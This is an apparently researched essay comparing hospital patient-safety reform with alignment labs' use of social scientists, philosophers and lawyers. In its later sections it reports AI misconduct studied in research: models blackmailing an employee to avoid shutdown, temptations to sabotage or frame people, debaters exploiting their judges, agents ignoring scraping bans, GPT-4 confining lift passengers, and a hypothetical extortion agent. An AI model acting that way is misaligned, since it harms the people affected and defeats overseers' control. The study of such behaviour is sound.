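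Britain shows this more clearly because the state runs its hospitals. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024) traces the patient safety movement there to lawsuits, the growth of hospital management and a series of scandals in the 1990s, including the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol. Doctors had regulated themselves since 1858 in return for an implicit promise to protect patients, and by 2000 much of the public no longer believed they were keeping it. That year a committee under the Chief Medical Officer estimated that 850,000 patients a year, one in ten of those admitted, suffered an adverse event in the National Health Service (NHS).

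The British government created a National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 and a national system for reporting incidents in 2003, and a succession of regulators began to inspect hospitals. American hospitals answered to a looser mixture of accreditors, insurers and large employers. Sirrs sees the new language of patient safety as reflecting doctors' declining autonomy and the state's growing role, which is nearly the opposite of doctors keeping the problem to themselves. British policymakers drew on psychology, human factors and Reason's model, and applied these ideas through managers and inspectors.

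### What hospitals borrowed

The Swiss cheese diagram spread widely, perhaps because a manager can explain it in a minute. It gives staff a reason to look past the last person who touched the patient. Travaglia objected that it directs attention to the holes when the cheese matters just as much, because someone has to explain why an organisation lets the same holes persist for decades. Hospital staff who know only the diagram also miss a later change in safety science. According to Wears and Sutcliffe, researchers have moved on to models in which accidents emerge from interactions between parts that may each be working properly.

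The psychologist Rebecca Lawton was more forgiving of the older ideas, arguing in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018) that hospitals had applied them in ways that were untrue to systems thinking, but that this was no reason to dismiss them. For example, American teaching hospitals limited trainee doctors' working hours in 2003 because good evidence showed that tired people make mistakes. According to Leape and Berwick, the limits did not address the main cause of the fatigue, which was very long single shifts.

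There is also some evidence that research came to focus less on "error". Neuhaus and colleagues found that in anaesthesia research citing the 1999 report, errors were a core topic at first but later gave way to teams and education. But anaesthetists had worked with outsiders for longer than other doctors, so the rest of medicine may not have made the same shift.

Checklists and protocols are a harder test of the thesis because some early results were striking. Intensive-care patients often have a tube in a large vein, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Leape and Berwick list two programmes that cut these infections by 95% and 92%, the first reported by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins Hospital. If a hospital can prevent nearly all of these infections with a borrowed tool, it has little need to share authority.

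Leape and Berwick received both figures in private letters, and they acknowledged that few large controlled studies existed. The hospitals in their table had been working hard on safety, and a hospital that starts a programme after an unusually bad year will probably see fewer infections the next year whatever it does. The table also describes the intervention as "protocol enforcement", and the enforcement may matter more than the protocol. If enforcement produced the drop in infections, a hospital that copied only the protocol would not get the same result.

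Catchpole, Bowie and colleagues argue in *Frontiers in human factors* (2020) that checklists and team training are valuable, but fail when hospitals ignore the wider system around them, as they tend to do. A checklist changes how a team works, so its effect depends on the task, the risks and the people. To explain why the same checklist helps one ward and not another, somebody has to watch the staff use it, because counting infections or deaths before and after can't reveal the reason.

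Staff may also think the trouble lies elsewhere. In 2016, Baggaley, Robb and colleagues asked British surgical staff what would most improve their workplace (*Improving the working environment for the delivery of safe surgical care*, 2019). The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist was well established by then. Every grade of doctor wanted more staff, and 15 of the senior surgeons' responses asked for fewer protocols.

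An alternative to enforcement is to make the right action easier. *A review of implementation aspects and sustainability* (2025) describes researchers who used human factors principles to design kits for maintaining the tubes. Infections fell significantly over 29 months. According to the review, infection specialists still make little use of human factors. A trial that gave some wards a checklist, some a checklist with an enforcer and others a redesigned kit would show how much human factors specialists add.

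### Who has the job?

Hospitals largely left safety scientists outside for at least a decade. Catchpole and colleagues write that research grants paid for most human factors work in health care, one project at a time, and that much of it took place in universities. Hospitals did create jobs in quality improvement and patient safety, but gave most of them to people without formal training in either. Since hospitals had money for these jobs, lack of money can't fully explain why they left safety scientists out.

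Catchpole and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Managers did not hire human factors specialists because they had seen no evidence of what a specialist could do, and specialists with no daily experience of a ward were sometimes not much use. A short course or a simple checklist was easier to sell.

The number of human factors specialists in the medical device industry grew greatly after the FDA began to require human factors work in device design in 2011. The same discipline struggled in American hospitals, where no regulator required its work. The comparison isn't perfect, since a pump, like a cockpit, has a designer and a defined set of users, whereas a hospital has grown piecemeal over generations.

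Hospitals in the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain and Portugal have more recently begun to employ qualified specialists who work beside clinicians every day. During the COVID-19 pandemic these specialists trained staff to use protective equipment, designed icons to help them put it on and take it off, and wrote checklists for turning patients onto their fronts. Several of the people who described this success held such posts themselves. They note that in most cases the specialist had to "actively insert themselves into the work", which suggests that hospitals did not need the specialist's approval.

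There is a reasonable case for leaving clinicians in charge. They know how the work is done, their colleagues listen to them, and they will still be on the ward after a research grant ends. Catchpole and colleagues, who have an interest in promoting their own profession of human factors, say that surgeons and anaesthetists are often well placed to lead work on teamwork, and that clinicians' use of human factors tools is an excellent place to start. But they want those clinicians to have proper training and a specialist to call on. *Safety I to Safety II* (2018) goes further and proposes a certified profession of patient safety, whose members would know one field well and several others well enough to use them.

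NHS organisations in England now similarly designate patient safety specialists. *Professionalising patient safety?* (2024) reports a survey of 184 of them. Most came from clinical professions other than medicine, chiefly nursing and midwifery. Only 16% had at least four-fifths of their working time formally set aside for the role, and 38% had no protected time at all. The posts are mostly senior, but they have moved some authority from doctors to nurses and brought in few outsiders. A nurse with no protected time is also unlikely to acquire interactional expertise in human factors.

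### Is care safer?

Finally, Wears and Sutcliffe claim that all this activity has produced little of value. Individual hospitals can point to gains, however. In Leape and Berwick's table, computerised prescribing cut medication errors by 81%, and emergency teams that respond when a patient starts to deteriorate cut cardiac arrests by 15%. Two studies found that preventable harm from drugs fell by 66% and 78% when a pharmacist joined the doctors on their rounds. The pharmacists already worked for the hospital, but this is the closest the table comes to a test of embedding, because someone with different training was at the bedside while the doctors made their decisions.

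National figures are less encouraging. *Poor quality care in healthcare settings* (2025) finds that about 10% to 12% of hospital patients in high-income countries suffered an adverse event each year from 2015 to 2024, and that the rate did not fall significantly. The review's numbers are rough. It also reports 12 million adverse events among roughly 10% of hospital patients in the United States in 2015, which would mean more than three events for every patient harmed.

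Many researchers now use a "trigger tool", in which reviewers search each record for clues that something went wrong. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* (2026) and *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery* (2025) both used it. This method finds far more events, many of them minor, so the difference between the 3.7% from New York and the 10% does not show that care has become more dangerous.

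| Patients | Method | Share with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| New York hospitals, 1984 | Screening, then review by two doctors | 3.7% |
| Colorado and Utah hospitals, 1992 | Similar record review | 2.9% |
| High-income countries, 2015 to 2024 | Summary of published estimates | about 10–12% |
| Three Mexican hospitals, 3,354 discharges | Trigger tool | 36.6% |
| 174 older surgical patients | Trigger tool | 75.3% |

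These differences come mostly from which patients were studied and which method was used. To detect a trend, researchers would have to apply one method to similar patients year after year. In 2005 Leape and Berwick complained that the United States had no comprehensive system for doing so. As with deaths under anaesthesia, a flat rate could also hide progress if patients had become sicker. The evidence rules out a cut close to the 50% that the 1999 report called for, but it is consistent with a modest improvement.

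Even a complete failure would not prove that safety scientists could have done better. Mao, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, looked for direct evidence and found only 28 usable studies from nearly twenty years, two of them randomised. Most of the studies reported benefits. In one randomised trial, surgeons made fewer errors in simulated keyhole surgery when they had a well-designed armrest. In two small Canadian studies, researchers redesigned the controls of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, and found fewer adverse drug events and faster work.

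However, only eight of the 28 studies measured errors or safety, while 20 measured the staff's comfort, workload or injuries. The interventions were mostly equipment, training and shift schedules, so the review doesn't show whether a hospital does better with a human factors specialist on its staff. Wears and Sutcliffe make a stronger case for their history of how the scientists lost their place than for their confidence in what equal partnership would achieve.

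Sutcliffe's best example of what such a partnership could offer concerns deaths after surgery. Death rates vary widely between hospitals, but complication rates are about the same, contrary to what most people assume. The hospitals with fewer deaths notice sooner when a patient is in trouble and rescue more of these patients. A programme that only counts errors would miss this difference, and Sutcliffe wants researchers to study what staff at the better hospitals do every day to stay alert.

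## Did alignment research get the social scientists it asked for in 2019?

Most hospitals borrowed the tools of safety science long before they hired anyone trained in it, but alignment researchers asked for outsiders early in their field's history. In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Both worked at OpenAI, which said in an accompanying announcement, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), that it was hiring social scientists to work on alignment full time.

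### The case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell started from the way developers train AI systems. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions about which of two actions or answers is better. The developers train a model to predict the replies, then train the AI system to produce what that model predicts people will prefer. If the replies contain a consistent mistake, the system can learn it.

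People do make such mistakes, and the wording of a question can change their answers. For example, OpenAI noted that people may judge an action differently if the question contains the word "morally". People may also lack the knowledge to answer or the time to think. Researchers can't work out from machine learning alone how these weaknesses will interact with a training method, so they have to run experiments on people.

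Most alignment researchers had a background in machine learning, which Irving and Askell did not think was enough preparation for designing such experiments. They wanted help from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, and from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law.

The last step is the easiest to dispute, because researchers can learn another discipline's methods. Academic anaesthetists, for example, learned human factors and did much of the research themselves. But Irving and Askell's first trials suggest that experiments on people are harder to design than they look.

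### A debate with people in every seat

The trials concerned debate, a training method that Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

Whether the honest side wins a debate depends on the judge. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief could reach answers they would never have found alone, but one who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed would train the systems to confirm it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they did not know whether most people meet it.

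AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. In their simplest version, two players see a photograph of a dog, but the judge does not. One player tells the truth, and the other tries to convince the judge that the animal is a cat. Both can draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees only the outlines. At the end, each player may show the judge one pixel, which is the only information in the debate that the players cannot falsify.

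In one game, the honest player marked a long, floppy ear. The liar marked part of the same ear and called it a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replied that part of the head would then be in a spot that showed brick. The liar claimed that the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answered that there would then be an edge inside a certain small rectangle, but the rectangle was all one colour, and the liar resigned. Each exchange narrowed the disagreement to a smaller area, and eventually a single pixel is enough to expose a lie.

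The honest player usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a person who was making them up would probably stumble, while an AI system might not. The game would then measure how badly people lie under pressure, which is not evidence about AI debaters.

They also staged debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed this, because the judge had hardly taken part. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two informal debates can't show whether the method works. But both difficulties came from the design of the experiment, which supports the case for hiring people who design experiments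 for a living.

### How well do people judge?

AI systems can now take the debaters' places. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online for five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements on an obscure scientific or technical subject. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had paid for research into the aircraft and then lost interest. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and chose again. Another group received advice from a single model defending one statement, which could be either of the two. Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges.

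| Judge | What the judge received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One-sided advice | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

People's accuracy rose with debate and not with advice, but the debate group had started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. The "true" statement about supersonic aircraft is imprecise, since the American ban covered only flights over land. Being right 58% of the time is also still poor for a supervisor.

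Irving and Askell had asked whether teams judge better than individuals. In this experiment, pooling people's votes after a debate produced the best human results. Group discussion did not help, as accuracy was 63% before it and 62% after.

Supervisors often see an AI system's answer with no opponent to criticise it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it had the correct answer to three of the four questions. They answered alone, questioned the model freely, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

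Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They caught more of its mistakes but were less willing to follow it in general, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and all these studies used models that are now old.

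Debate may also help least the people who need it most. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debate worked better than one-sided advice on contested factual claims, but that people who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most.

The earlier history is just as mixed. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes human debates at OpenAI in late 2019 about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Early debates failed even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed afterwards to have meant something else. The team then let a debater question several "copies" of the opponent who could not confer, so that a vague story would produce contradictory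 answers. Two-person teams were one way to imitate the copies. This change seemed to help, but the team was still looking for an answer to arguments so large that the honest debater knows a flaw exists but can't find it.

Researchers elsewhere then found that short debates did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. A group in New York got better results when it hired half of New York University's debating team to argue about stories the judges had not read. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reported that judges did significantly better with debates than with one-sided advice and had a more realistic sense of how sure to be, but warned that the experiment covered only one kind of task. Irving thinks the experiments since OpenAI's were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem of oversized arguments.

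### When raters share a mistake

In ordinary training, a person compares two answers and picks one, without a debate. If raters' mistakes are random, a developer can compensate by collecting more ratings, as Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention, shows. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common bias cuts each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and extra ratings will make it even less likely to be right.

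Psychologists have studied such biases for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, and people tend to stop searching once an answer seems good enough. But *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text, which AI developers ask people to rate. It cites sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, as a sign that training on such ratings can produce shallow results.

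The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is offering to fund research on these questions. The questions listed in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* draw on Irving and Askell's ideas and include whether developers should give less weight to raters who misjudge their own accuracy, whether more time to reflect helps, and whether people ignore an AI assistant or follow it slavishly.

Theorists need this information too. Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a form of debate in which a debater can win only with an argument that still holds if the judge is wrong some small fraction of the time. A reader asked how anyone could measure that fraction when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions that matter. An experimenter can measure it on questions with known answers, but must then argue that people err about as often on the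 rest. Psychologists face the same difficulty whenever they generalise from a laboratory task.

People also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Irving and Askell mostly set this problem aside because aligning a system with one person was hard enough. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on rules with broad support. This gave the public some influence, but only over general principles. Two people can vote for the same rule and disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it, so a vote on principles can't replace research on how people judge cases.

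### Models in the judge's seat

The plan in 2019 was for people to stand in for AI systems, but now AI systems often stand in for people, both as raters in training and as participants in research. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be brittle. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people, compared with more than 75,000 by models.

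Some models were also far better judges than people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, while people picked it 58% of the time after reading one. But the models had probably seen the facts in their training data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge questions that nobody has answered yet.

Debate helped GPT-5.2 and badly misled Gemma. Claude did worse with it, though that may have been chance. A company that tried debate only on Claude would have seen no benefit and could easily have concluded that debate would not help people either.

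Panels made up of copies of one model also judge debates poorly. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief about the topic and had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven judges were the same model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

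Rahman and colleagues had models imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A researcher who used these models as substitutes to estimate how often people judge wrongly would have underestimated the error rate by about eight percentage points, and could have discovered this only by testing people.

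Models have therefore taken over the role of debater, which people were only ever meant to fill temporarily. Researchers still need to find out how people judge, and greater automation could increase that need. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research under pressure to produce good results, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An experiment with reviewers could test this prediction.

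It is harder to say whether money for social scientists was spent on models instead, since companies rarely publish what they spend on such work. Participants themselves are cheap. Recchia and colleagues paid £18.16 each, or about £3,500 for the 192 people in their first study. Speed probably matters more than cost. Before any model could replace a human judge, Barnes and colleagues dropped their plan to show debates to large numbers of online workers and compare the results statistically. They debated among themselves instead, with a target of more than 90% correct judgements, partly because this was much faster to measure.

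### Whose questions?

When the appeal appeared, several OpenAI researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford University and were meeting regularly with social scientists. The main researchers on the debate experiments were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. Ouyang had come from academic psychology. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described making a similar move, from studying how people exploit loopholes to working on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team.

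UK AISI, where Irving became chief scientist, has done the most to bring in social scientists. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist, works on its alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is one of its research directors. A fund that UK AISI runs with other backers accepts applications from cognitive scientists, and in 2025 it awarded alignment grants of £50,000 to £1 million. That October, Irving spoke at a conference meant to bring experts from other fields into alignment, and published the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

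But *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychology of the judgements used in training as still "strikingly under-examined". Cognitive scientists have an interest in saying so, but the co-authors include Irving, who asked for social scientists in 2019 and still saw the gap seven years later.

Some critics had doubted that the invitation was broad enough. *AI's social sciences deficit*, by Sloane and a co-author, argued that technologists should make full use of the social sciences, not only their quantitative methods. Irving and Askell's list of disciplines left out sociology, anthropology and history, and the questions were to come from machine learning. This can miss things. For example, when online workers rushed through their tasks, the OpenAI team looked for better judges. A sociologist might have asked how the workers were paid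 and what reason they had to care, which matters if such workers also supply the ratings for training.

This criticism fits the original plan better than it fits later work at UK AISI. Irving and Askell admitted that they could not specify all the experiments they needed, and they wanted to hear from people with other backgrounds. Cognitive scientists have since raised questions of their own. Voudouris and colleagues, for example, ask how talking to AI systems changes people's values, which developers usually treat as a fixed target. But their proposed speakers were mostly cognitive scientists and computational modellers, so the kind of research Sloane wanted is still scarce.

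One can argue instead that alignment mostly needed better technical work, since debate research has advanced without needing psychologists. Computer scientists devised the questioning of copies, and theorists proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to deal with oversized arguments. According to Carro and colleagues' review, a 2026 experiment found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than standard training on AI feedback did. In another experiment, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the model that judged them.

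Judged by the volume of work, the technical side probably has the stronger argument. But the OpenAI team watched people argue and discovered how debaters evade challenges, and the theory still depends on a human error rate that nobody has measured for the questions that matter. Alignment research may have too few social scientists even if it needs far fewer of them than engineers.

On the four-degree scale, the field as a whole gives social scientists a service role, and a few places embed them. Cognitive scientists have held posts at companies and now hold them at UK AISI, where they help frame the questions. The questions in the companies' published work came mainly from machine learning. This record contains no evidence of a social scientist with the power to reject a training method or a safety claim, which shared authority would require. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues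 report that any developer changed its training because of their findings.

The arrangement has also depended heavily on one person. Irving co-wrote the appeal, worked on the OpenAI experiments, moved to DeepMind and then led the science at UK AISI. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he is now cofounder and chief scientist of a new group called Resolution. Jeffrey Cooper's place among the anaesthetists in Boston similarly depended on the head of his department. The posts at UK AISI will count as lasting integration only if the institute keeps filling them under leaders who did not write the appeal.

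## What have philosophers, lawyers and clinicians changed at AI laboratories?

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 appeal for social scientists, is now head of personality alignment at Anthropic, Claude's developer. She is a lead author of Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word account of the values and character the company wants the model to have. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the document in training, both when Claude learns from examples and when it learns by trial and error. Askell's work therefore influences the product more directly than the Wright Field psychologists' work influenced the cockpit, since they could only send the engineers suggestions.

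Lawyers and clinicians have also tried to change how AI models behave, but mostly from outside the companies.

### Philosophers write the constitution

Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names four philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. In July Harvey Lederman, a philosopher on leave from the University of Texas, announced that he was moving to Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" while continuing to teach at New York University. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them".

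The list is incomplete, and readers who added to it described much looser arrangements. One of them, Samuel Elgin, gives an AI program a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its argument, and then tells the company what went well and badly. Elgin calls the programming "completely beyond me". Another reader, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics, had found that most jobs at AI companies required programming skills.

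OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Liang reports in *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap* that the company treats safety largely as an engineering problem. But according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the company used "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. Both could be true if OpenAI consulted many philosophers but hired few of them.

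Anthropic's constitution shows what philosophers can do with a permanent post. The first version, from 2023, was a list of short principles. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. The principles sometimes conflicted, and the document gave little guidance on what to do when they did. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the new version as a move from explicit principles towards judgement in each situation.

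*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists two philosophers as lead authors. The second, Joe Carlsmith, left a grant-making organisation for Anthropic and described his new job as "helping with the design of Claude's character/constitution/spec". The other named authors include Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and "several Claude models". So philosophers helped decide what kind of document it should be, rather than only commenting on a list that engineers had drawn up.

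### Does it help to teach a model reasons?

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model handles email at a fictional company and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Askell, looked for training that would stop this sort of behaviour.

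Three tests tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of examples in which the model resisted similar temptations helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the model in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons.

In the most efficient training data, a user facing a dilemma asked for advice and Claude gave a thoughtful answer. The data contained no temptations for the model itself.

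| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A low score on a misbehaviour test means little if the model was trained on near-copies of it, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on temptations like those in the test did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had already seen this problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on such temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved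 far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

To make the advice data, Anthropic divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. This is the best evidence that the philosophers' text affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constitution's content and how much from writing a second draft. To find out, Anthropic could ask Claude to rewrite the same answers to fit some other document, or simply to make them better.

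The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In similar experiments, the benefit lasted through later training by trial and error.

Early results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. The researchers trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, and the two scored about the same on realistic tests of conversations and tasks.

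These findings can be reconciled with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious training carried over badly. They tried many sets of training data before they found ones that worked, and picking the best of many attempts tends to make it look more effective than it is. The separate audit makes such an overestimate less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also used different documents and a different model, so the two companies may have tested different things. Anthropic's own results also showed a sign of shallowness, since the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could become less effective as models grow more capable, though they have seen no evidence of this yet.

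The content of a specification does seem to matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models could end up with different values. Researchers could use the same method to test whether philosophers write better specifications than engineers do, by training one model on each group's text. So far the experiments show that a document written under philosophers' leadership can improve a model, but not that philosophers were needed to write it.

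### An agent told to commit a crime

Lawyers at AI companies ordinarily look after the company's own legal position. Proposals to make models obey the law have come mostly from universities and research institutes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* has 17 authors, none of whom gives an AI company as an affiliation, though one of them, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, also works at DeepMind. Cullen O'Keefe, who has done most to develop the idea, first set it out in *Law-Following AI*, a series of posts with a note that they did not represent OpenAI's views.

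The law review article *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loyal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for somebody. A law-following agent serves its user only within the law, while an "AI henchman" treats the law as one more risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

They illustrate the difference with a criminal gang in 2028 that tells an agent to find and extort people in a cryptocurrency chat group who have recently made a lot of money. A 16-year-old called Kendall posts a picture showing that $1,000 has turned into more than $100,000. The agent works out his real name from an email address and buys details of his family and classmates from data brokers. It then fabricates compromising images of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people unless he hands over 90% of the money. Kendall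 pays, and the agent launders the proceeds.

A law-following agent would refuse at the start because it is being told to commit extortion, while a henchman would refuse only if the gang seemed likely to be caught. Human accomplices sometimes lose their nerve or testify in return for a lighter sentence. A gang that replaced them with henchmen would no longer have that weakness.

Extortion requires intent, and lawyers disagree about whether software can have any. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this question by asking whether a human who did the same things would probably be breaking the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on their proposal, traces its basis to ordinary agency law, under which an employee who breaks the law on the employer's orders is still accountable.

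The case becomes harder if the gang divides the work. One agent reads the chat group, another matches an email address to a name, and a third compiles a list of somebody's classmates. None of these orders is obviously unlawful. A locksmith who cuts a key for a burglar is in a similar position, and the locksmith's legal liability depends partly on what he or she knew, but an agent given one small task may have almost no information about the rest of the plan.

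O'Keefe and colleagues also want to punish the user, but they think this is a weak safeguard where the user is hard to hold responsible. They worry most about government. A soldier has a duty to disobey an order to murder a politician, but a military AI system without such a constraint might carry it out. The official who gave the order might have legal immunity.

They also expect some customers to prefer an agent that will break the law for them. To the user, every legal constraint makes an agent less useful, so a company that builds law-following agents may lose business to one that doesn't. If that is right, companies won't keep building law-following agents voluntarily, and somebody will have to require them to.

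Most unlawful behaviour by agents will probably happen while they carry out lawful requests. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests this with websites that forbid automatic copying of their contents (scraping), either in their terms of service or in a file that programs are supposed to read. Under neutral instructions, agents obeyed these bans less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) similarly found that agents tend to put the task ahead of legal limits.

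Such tests are still crude. A website's terms are a private company's rules, and ignoring them is not always illegal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests that they could fulfil by breaking European law, but it checks only single steps. In its worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, so the researchers had to discard the rest. Even so, the scraping result is too low for occasional misunderstandings to explain.

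### Reading a rule like a judge

Lawyers also know a lot about vague rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple who did not know that the city was in lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

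The model had followed a possible reading of the law. Precedents, a hierarchy of laws and a higher court would have limited a judge's choice of readings, but developers who train a model on written principles have few such safeguards.

He and colleagues took 56 rules from Claude's original constitution and asked five open models to judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

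They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who gave each verdict. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two. They then told all five judges to use the same method of interpretation. Two of the twelve methods, reading a law narrowly by its text and reading it broadly by its purpose, corresponded to the main schools of American legal interpretation. The others came from more specific rules that courts use.

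On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method. No single method worked best for every rule. The researchers also had a program rewrite ambiguous rules until different methods gave more similar verdicts, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute, and this reduced disagreement too.

But all five judges could agree on a wrong reading, such as taking a rule against harm to cover only physical harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) focuses more on which reading is right. Drawing on the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein, it proposes that models settle doubtful cases by looking to underlying values and past examples, and that developers bring public reasoning into the process.

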